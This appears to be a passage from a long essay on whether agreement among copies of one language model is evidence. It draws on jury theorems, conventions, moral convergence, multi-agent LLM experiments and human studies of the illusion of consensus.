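Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 real copies, and their results went in the same direction as the simulation of 10,000. On false claims, groups of Qwen2.5 7B ended at an average confidence of 0.73 and groups of Gemma 3 4B at 0.79, while groups of Llama 3.1 8B ended at 0.14. These runs covered only four claims, two of them false. Over a wider set of 15 false claims, a single exchange made the Qwen and Gemma models slightly less confident on average, so their results may be particular to the claims in the simulation.

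Like Yang, Dhayalkar regressed the final average on the initial one. For the two smallest models the slope was about zero, which in Yang's framework is a sign of the model prior. But after an exchange these models became more confident by nearly the same amount whether the claim was true or false, so they seem to have been agreeing with whatever claim they discussed. A slope near zero shows only that the starting opinions didn't matter. To attribute the result to the model prior, an experimenter also has to check that it matches what a copy says alone, as Yang did for the flat Earth.

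A population that becomes confident of true and false claims alike provides no evidence about either, because the likelihood ratio of its consensus is about 1. The Llama populations became confident of true claims and rejected false ones, so their consensus was informative, at least on the claims in the experiment. When either kind of population agrees on a claim, the final count looks the same, and only a test on claims with known answers can tell the two kinds apart.

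The two studies differ on whether agents ever move away from a peer's opinion. Yang saw this in none of five leading models, while Dhayalkar saw it in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the model. Model size or the way each study measured opinions may explain the difference. Some of Dhayalkar's cases may not be reactions to the peer, since the models' confidence drifted even when they were shown no peer's opinion.

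### When different models talk

Mixing models makes votes more independent, but discussion can undo this. Minegishi and colleagues also ran populations with equal numbers of a large, a medium and a small model from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model was assigned a different meaningless string, which filled its agents' memories at the start. In all seven families, the population settled on the strongest model's string most often. With only two models, it settled on the larger one's string 67% to 83% of the time. When the three models were about the same size but came from different families, none had a clear advantage.

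No string was correct, so accuracy can't explain why the group adopted the stronger models' strings. Minegishi and colleagues found that stronger models more closely follow the majority of what is already in their memory, so they keep repeating their own string while the others change theirs more often. On a real question, a stronger model may also be right more often, but the group would tend to adopt its answer even when it is wrong.

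Discussion can therefore make a mixed panel's agreement no stronger evidence than one model's opinion. In the earlier example with models A and B, a thousand copies of each that agree on yes without contact raise the probability of yes from 50% to 87%. If B's copies always adopt the answer A's copies favour after discussion, the same 2,000 votes raise it only to 80%, as A's copies would alone. An observer can recover the lost evidence if someone recorded the answers B's copies gave before the discussion.

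## What can agreement on a norm be evidence for?

In the example with models A and B, the claim was true or false whatever the copies said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, the theorems require a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is in the group, how they deliberate or how they combine their votes. When copies agree on a norm (a rule about how to behave), there may be no such answer. Their agreement might be evidence that the group follows the rule, that the rule is morally right, or that people in general would approve of it.

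### A convention holds because the group follows it

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people gain by coordinating their actions and have more than one way to do it. Driving on the right is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

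- everyone conforms to it
- everyone expects everyone else to conform
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do
- everyone would prefer that all follow some alternative, provided that at least all but one followed that

These facts must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

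If 970 of 1,000 drivers keep right, the count is excellent evidence that keeping right is the convention, because conformity is part of what makes it one. Lewis's final definition of convention allows for a few exceptions. The count also gives a newcomer a good reason to keep right. But a jury theorem adds nothing here, since the majority can't be mistaken about which side it uses.

The number of copies that agree on a convention doesn't show that the convention is good. Suppose two copies in a naming game each gain 100 points if both choose Q, gain 50 if both choose M, and lose 50 if they choose differently. Once everyone chooses M, a copy that switches to Q alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 50. M can therefore be a stable convention even though every copy would score higher if they all chose Q.

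The count also doesn't show whether the copies share a convention or just a habit. Everyone sleeps, for example, but people don't sleep because others do. The naming-game copies that chose A before meeting any others may have had only a habit like this. Their choice becomes a convention only if they would switch to another letter once the others did. An experimenter can test this by pairing a copy with partners who always choose B.

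Even then, the copies in that game lacked the common knowledge that Lewis requires, because nobody had told them that they belonged to a larger group. Tyler Burge thinks Lewis requires too much self-understanding. In Burge's example, an isolated society believes that its language is the only possible one, yet its members speak it by convention. By a looser standard like Burge's, the copies' letter could also count as a convention.

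Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, object that a convention is also about what people *should* do. Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms, because people expect and prefer conformity and reproach those who deviate. Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, and that a convention can survive even when few people follow it, as with thank-you notes after a dinner party. To learn whether copies treat a rule as binding, an observer would have to see how they respond when one of them breaks it.

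### Convergence as evidence in ethics

Someone who says that slavery is wrong doesn't usually mean that most people condemn it. If the claim is correct by some standard that the vote doesn't create, a jury theorem can apply. That standard can depend on human minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, it can even be one that a society constructed, as long as the society constructed it before the vote.

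*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) examines an argument by Michael Smith and Michael Huemer that growing moral agreement supports moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. People in many countries used to accept slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from voting, and far fewer do now. When physicists who once disagreed come to agree, the best explanation is usually that they have discovered how things are. Smith and Huemer think the best explanation of moral convergence is similar.

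Bernard Williams accepted that moral views might converge but doubted that moral facts would be the reason. Hassan describes other possible reasons. A speaker may win people over by eloquence or good looks, or people may be afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment by Sherif, people watched a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their first judgments differed widely but converged once they had to describe the movement to the group. Conquest and occupation can also deprive people of the means to keep up their own moral traditions. Hassan concludes that moral realists need historical evidence that people changed their minds because they recognised sound arguments.

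Nathan Cofnas attributes much of the trend to self-interest, but *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021) disputes that explanation. *The Argument from Agreement* (Sauer, 2019) reverses the realists' argument, claiming that agreement is evidence *against* mind-independent moral facts because we should expect a great deal of moral disagreement if such facts existed. The dispute is partly about a likelihood ratio, since agreement supports realism only if it is more probable under realism than under the alternatives. Philosophers have no agreed way to estimate those probabilities.

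The common-origin objection applies to a particular moral claim as it did to the two newspapers. If people condemn a practice only because they had the same teachers, their number adds nothing to whatever reason there was to trust the teachers. The teachers may have been right, but anyone who wants to defend the belief has to defend its source.

### Copies with the same upbringing

The convergence argument concerns people who once disagreed, and it is stronger when their starting points were more varied. But copies of a model agree from the first answer because one training process gave them the same weights, so the common-origin objection applies fully to them.

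Some of that origin lies early in training. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models, which are built on existing language models and score answers so that a training program can reinforce the better ones. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, or connection with others. The difference remained even when the human preference data and the later training were identical. Developers who use the same base model may therefore pass on some of the same values without intending to.

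In the jury example, a thousand unanimous copies multiplied the odds by 4, because their weights and prompt favoured the right answer on 80% of questions. For moral questions, nobody has an undisputed answer key for measuring that percentage. Moral benchmarks often use human annotators' judgments instead, so a high score shows that the model agrees with those people. Someone who thinks models have no insight into morality might put the percentage at 50%, in which case the copies' agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

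An observer can still test whether a model responds to moral reasons by changing details that should matter and details that shouldn't. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested models on everyday dilemmas of the kind people post on Reddit. When given the same dilemma again, a model changed its verdict 4% to 13% of the time. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what chance alone would produce, but telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The required answer format also had a large effect. Verdicts matched across the structured formats only 67.6% of the time, and across all three formats tested only 35.7% of the time.

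A thousand copies could therefore be nearly unanimous about a dilemma, then nearly unanimous for the opposite verdict when another character tells the story. Sachdeva suggests that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social context. That may sometimes be reasonable, but it seems unlikely to justify so many reversals. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the language of the prompt also affects models' verdicts.

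*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models with nudges towards or away from the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. On its index, 1 means that nudges in both directions work equally well, and a higher score means that nudges towards the correct answer work better. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral questions. On questions where at least seven of the nine models had initially agreed, they scored 1.77 and 0.94. Agreement between models was therefore no sign that they could tell a good moral nudge from a bad one. When GPT-4o, an older model, could reason at length, its rate of giving in to appeals to moral authority rose from 10% to 56%.

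A stable decision doesn't prove that a model responds to consequences either. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same decision with and without a description of the consequences in 73% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. There may be good reasons to keep the same decision, or the model may be ignoring the consequences.

### When different models agree

Different models also reach many of the same moral verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. Philosophers also dispute most of the other 21, such as whether to torture someone to find a ticking bomb. The models may agree on the 79 because the moral reasons are clear, or because the people who wrote their training text nearly all agreed. Both explanations predict the same pattern, since people also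 tend to agree where the reasons are clear.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Ten models chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair. But these correlations seem to compare overall profiles across ten broad values, so two models could have the same profile and still differ on many individual dilemmas. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with that of 47 people, so the choice of dilemmas and options may account for much of the similarity.

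Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the verdicts and reasons that people and language models gave on 500 short moral scenarios. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. On average, pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people. The gap was larger for some of the reasons, which people and models chose from a fixed list.

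| Reasons chosen | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moral principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is or isn't just | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, judges could pick several principles, and the figure is the number both judges picked divided by the number either picked. The other rows give the share of cases in which both judges chose the same reason.

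In one scenario, a driver says he needn't pay a toll because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. In another, a seller thinks he deserves a recommendation from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but none of the three leading models did.

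Shared training would explain why the models' reasons resemble one another more than people's do. But judges would also give similar reasons if they had all found the correct ones. The reasons a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict. The five annotators came from similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

Kirgis (2025), however, in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire and found that models differed in the moral foundations they relied on, which are broad concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The differences were larger among more capable models. If that holds generally, a single moral outlook can't fully explain why models reach the same verdicts. Their agreement would then be somewhat stronger evidence, though still weaker than agreement between judges with no shared sources.

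Even models from different countries may have sources in common. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models lean towards American values. It suggests two possible causes: similar training data, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Companies disclose too little about their training to confirm or rule out either one.

### Does one answer already stand for many people?

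A defender of counting copies might reply that a model's training data contain the moral judgments of a vast number of people, so the model's answer could be more like the result of a poll than one person's opinion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It cites work in which researchers identified moral categories from models' internal activations, which suggests that models can learn such categories from text without being taught morality directly.

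Suppose a model always gives the answer favoured by most of 101 people, who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. One person's opinion multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 1.5. The majority is right 98% of the time, so one copy's answer multiplies those odds by almost 50 and is as much evidence as the opinions of many people.

But a second copy's answer only repeats the same poll, so treating a thousand copies' answers as separate polls would count each of the 101 people a thousand times.

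Real training data also differ from a poll of independent judges, because writers quote one another and grow up with the same traditions, and some groups write far more of the available text than others. The common-origin objection therefore applies to the writers as well as to the copies. Later training can also move the model's answer away from what most of those writers thought.

### How many respondents is a model worth?

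Researchers and companies also use models to simulate survey respondents. These simulations are meant to show what people think, so the correct answer again doesn't depend on the copies, and someone can check it by asking people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a way to calculate how many human respondents such a simulation is worth.

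A surveyor gives a model k different personal profiles, collects k answers and calculates a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average of the human population 95% of the time. In its simplest form, this is

average answer ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval to allow for the model's errors. As k grows, the interval closes in on the *model's* average. In an example from Huang and colleagues, 40% of people would say yes but the model's average is 60%. With up to about six answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 onwards, it no longer contains the true 40%.

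Huang and colleagues choose k using similar questions that real people have already answered. For each possible k, they count how often the people's average falls outside the simulated interval. They take the largest k for which this happens on at most 2.5% of questions, both at that k and at every smaller one. The limit is half of the permitted 5% because the people surveyed are only a sample. When an interval misses the true average, the sample's average can be off in the direction of the interval and fall inside it, so the count may include only about half of the misses.

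Dividing this k by C gives an estimate of how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. Huang and colleagues compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. In their comparison, a fixed number of real people are hidden in the model, and one of them, picked at random, answers each query. If there are 58 people, each will answer about 17 of a thousand queries. The surveyor learns those 58 people's opinions more precisely but doesn't hear from anyone else.

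Huang and colleagues tested eight models, with C set to 2 and a more cautious version of the interval. On 385 questions about Americans' social and political opinions, GPT-4o did best, with answers worth about as much as those of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated how often pupils would answer correctly, every model's answers were worth about as much as those of 20 pupils or fewer. Newer models may do better, and the figures depend on how the surveyor writes the prompts.

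When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, a random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, while a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about three. A surveyor who counted a thousand simulated answers as answers from a thousand people would therefore claim far too much precision.

Agreement between different models doesn't guarantee that they represent people well either. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and people judged which sentences in a text matter. The models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with human readers. People often disagree on this task, so a panel of models would make their opinions look much more uniform than they are.

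### A creed among agents

In early 2026, agents on the social network Moltbook produced something that looked like a religion. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a public site where only agents run by language models post, comment and vote, with over two million registered. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents and found 50 forums about religion. The most notable was for Crustafarianism, a five-tenet creed that describes consciousness as molting and promises that memories will survive in backup files.

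The forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, or fewer than one subscriber for every 500 agents studied. Even these counts may overstate the number of separate sources. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found one post title 413 times on the site, all connected with a single persona, which suggests a coordinated campaign. It also found sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes within days of the site's launch. These may have come from the agents' prompts, their influence on one another, or both.

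How to interpret the creed's spread also depends on which models the agents ran on, which we can't learn from a count of accounts. If most subscribers ran on one model, the creed might be little more than what that model tends to write on such a site. If they ran on several, shared weights would be a weaker explanation, but the site would still be a common cause. Its name and its term for forums, "submolts", already suggest molting, the creed's central image.

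There is little sign that the agents persuaded one another on a large scale. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites findings that only 4.1% of interactions on Moltbook were reciprocal and that 88.8% of comments were shallow, as well as evidence that what agents wrote stayed diverse.

The posts show that agents can produce and elaborate a creed within days, but not that the creed guides what agents do. To show that it guides them, a researcher would need to find, for example, that agents who had read the tenets backed up their memory files more often than similar agents who hadn't, or that they rebuked others for not doing so.

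## Do people discount agreement that comes from one source?

Readers of the creed on Moltbook can't see which models its subscribers run on. People who do know that many voices share a source still have to give the extra voices little weight. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with human sources such as experts quoted in the news.

### Four articles, one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 Americans in each. In the first, participants read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that it would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't, each citing a different expert. Another group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The rest read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much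 they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

The table shows how many points higher the ratings were with four supporting articles than with one.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with participants recalling the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
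| Japan's economy, only participants who had just called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, repeating one source was almost as persuasive as adding new ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants had noticed the repetition, since they could usually pick the cited experts from a list. In the first experiment, the result held even among those who made no mistakes in doing so.

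Before the fourth experiment, half the participants said that articles with separate sources would be more believable than articles that shared one. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people believe they should discount repetition but fail to do so. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because the comparison involved only about 80 people, too few to rule out that the six-point gap was real.

In the bear experiment, the sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen a bear on campus. Here participants discounted repetition heavily, perhaps because it was obvious that four articles about one witness all relied on the same person's account.

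### When repetition stops working

People also discount repetition when there is enough of it. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed participants mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Participants first saw one post on each side, then nine more in favour, three at a time. For some participants each post cited a new expert, while for others every supporting post cited the same expert through a different news outlet.

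The first three extra posts raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising when the posts came from new experts but levelled off when they came from the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern. The levelling off resembles the correct response to copies of a model, whose first few votes add some evidence and later ones almost none. But participants gave the first three repeats about as much weight as posts from three new experts. Both experiments excluded people who failed a memory check on the experts' names, so less attentive readers may do worse.

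People differ in how sensitive they are to shared sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), 78 Americans each judged 60 real claims. Most were about equally persuaded whether or not the people who agreed had used the same sources. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement. In *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus* (Ransom, Perfors and Stephens, 2021), the number of posts affected beliefs more than the number of people on each side did, and the variety of arguments hardly mattered, which favours anyone who can generate posts in bulk.

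Some people prefer independent sources but don't give them more weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked more than 440 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that one expert had already called arson. They could consult a second expert who had read the first report or one who hadn't. Participants generally preferred the one who hadn't, but his report didn't change their beliefs any more than the other expert's did. All of them saw both reports and had to imagine having read only one, which may have hidden a difference.

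### How much should repetition count?

To judge whether people give repetition too much weight, researchers need a standard for how much it deserves. The usual standard is the likelihood ratio of all the reports taken together, as in the earlier example of the two newspapers. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) explain how to calculate it with Bayesian networks in *The problem of dependency*. These are causal networks like Dietrich and List's, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes.

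Anyone who builds a network to represent witnesses' reports must specify why the witnesses might agree. Two doctors may give the same diagnosis because they looked at the same test results, had the same training, or talked to each other. Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to overlook the redundancy in shared evidence but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. Copies of a model that answer the same prompt share both evidence and background, so a user who knows this might discount their agreement at least partly.

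Two readings from one source can be stronger evidence than one reading from each of two sources. Pilditch and colleagues cite a result by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann that shows this for measuring devices that may be faulty. If one device in ten works perfectly and the rest give a positive reading at random 20% of the time, two positive readings from the same device multiply the odds by 3.8, while one from each of two devices multiplies them by only 2.4. A faulty device would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second reading is evidence that the device works. Similarly, repeated samples from a model can show that it isn't guessing at random, but they can't reveal an error it makes every time.

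Readers may also have good reason to trust a source that others keep citing. Yousif and colleagues point out that journalists choose whom to quote, so four articles citing one expert may mean that the expert is highly qualified. Connor Desai and colleagues say that, for this reason, participants in earlier studies often saw a frequently cited source as especially credible. This inference resembles Coady's argument about people who are good at choosing whom to believe.

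That justifies some extra trust, but probably not as much as the participants gave. If every expert is right 80% of the time, four independent experts who agree multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. A single expert would have to be right 99.6% of the time to provide as much evidence, which is hardly possible for economic forecasts.

The participants may instead have given the separate experts little credit. In the first experiment, the average rating was about 57 with one optimistic article and 72 with four different experts. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the three extra experts together multiplied the odds by only about 1.9. Participants may have suspected that economists all use the same data and theories. If so, the separate experts deserved only slightly more weight than the repeated one. This would also explain the bear experiment, since eyewitnesses clearly have evidence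 of their own.

Neither explanation justifies counting copies of one model separately, because the copies didn't choose their weights and they certainly learned from the same data.

### Several AI advisers

Someone who consults several AI advisers is right to be less confident after a close vote. In the earlier example from Sasahara and colleagues, with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is less reliable after an 8 to 6 vote than on average across all votes.

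But some disagreement is normal. In this example, at least two of the 14 advisers dissent in 95% of cases. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost never wrong.

Shared errors make a panel look more united. Sasahara and colleagues also simulated 14 advisers with the same 70% accuracy but a latent correlation of 0.5. At least two dissented in only 63% of cases, and the chance that all 14 were wrong rose from 1 in 20 million with independent errors to 1 in 66. Fourteen copies from the jury example would have at least two dissenters only 42% of the time, and all would be wrong about 1 time in 22. A user who sees disagreement as a warning would find the copies more reassuring than independent advisers.

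Experiments confirm that unanimous AI advisers are persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of prediction program, all taken from one larger model trained on 500 cases. Each was right 70% of the time. The table shows the results for three advisers when two or all three disagreed with the participant's first answer.

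| Prediction | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to a 2 to 1 majority's answer | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a 2 to 1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous panels led more participants to change their answers, including many who had been right. Participants with three advisers were still somewhat more accurate than those with one on the income and dating predictions, but those with five were not significantly more accurate than those with one.

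In Song, Tan and colleagues' *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), about 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone heard the same scripted arguments, however many agents presented them. When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents shifted opinions towards the agents' view by 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while one agent shifted them slightly the other way. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one.

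Participants reported more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but didn't report being more influenced by the agents' information. Song and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the agents as parts of one system repeating itself. If so, people can give in to repeated claims even when they recognise the repetition. But with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in the influence of the agents' information.

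In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. When one agent opposed the participant and the other two later switched to its side, confidence rose later but ended higher than when only one agent ever opposed the participant. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even without new information. Some participants, however, suspected that the agents were coordinating and became more attached to their original view.

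None of these experiments compared people who knew the agents had a common origin with people who didn't. Tsuchiya and Baba presented the decision trees as independent advisers. Song and colleagues told participants how many AI agents they would meet, but they don't mention a shared model or script in their account of the instructions. Lee and Lee don't report telling participants that one model ran all three agents.

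### Do language models discount shared sources?

Language models also have to weigh agreeing reports, for example when one agent summarises the answers of several others. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which simulated agreement among peers led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. One peer arguing for the right answer reduced these errors. In Yang's measurements, an unattributed number shifted an agent's opinion almost as much as a neighbour's opinion did, so the source of a claim may have little effect on models.

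Neither finding shows whether a model would give less weight to five reports if it learned that they had one source. To test this directly, researchers could show a model the same five reports and tell it either that they all repeat one source or that they come from five independent sources. If each source is right 80% of the time and the model starts at even odds, five agreeing reports should raise its probability that the claim is true to 80% if they repeat one source and to 99.9% if the sources are independent.

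### What kind of disclosure helps?

Naming the shared source isn't enough to make people discount the agreement. Yousif and colleagues' participants could see and remember the repeated name, and asking them to recall it before rating the claim made little difference to their ratings.

Explaining how the sources reached their conclusions seems to work better. In a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, people were more persuaded by separate sources than by a repeated one only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Connor Desai says in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* that the illusion weakens when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, likewise found that independence affects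 people's judgments when they can see why it matters.

These studies are about human sources. For AI agents, Lee and Lee propose showing users whether the agents share tools, memory or sources, and when agents reuse the same evidence. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing several displays, such as individual verdicts alone or verdicts with the vote margin and an estimate of confidence. Each display would also explain how much disagreement to expect. Neither group has tested its proposals on users.

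If the results for human sources carry over, a label saying that all the agents run on one model may do little by itself to make users discount their agreement, because it resembles the repeated expert's name. Telling users what the shared model implies might help more. For the copies in the jury example, the label could say that when one copy gets a question wrong, another also does 65% of the time.
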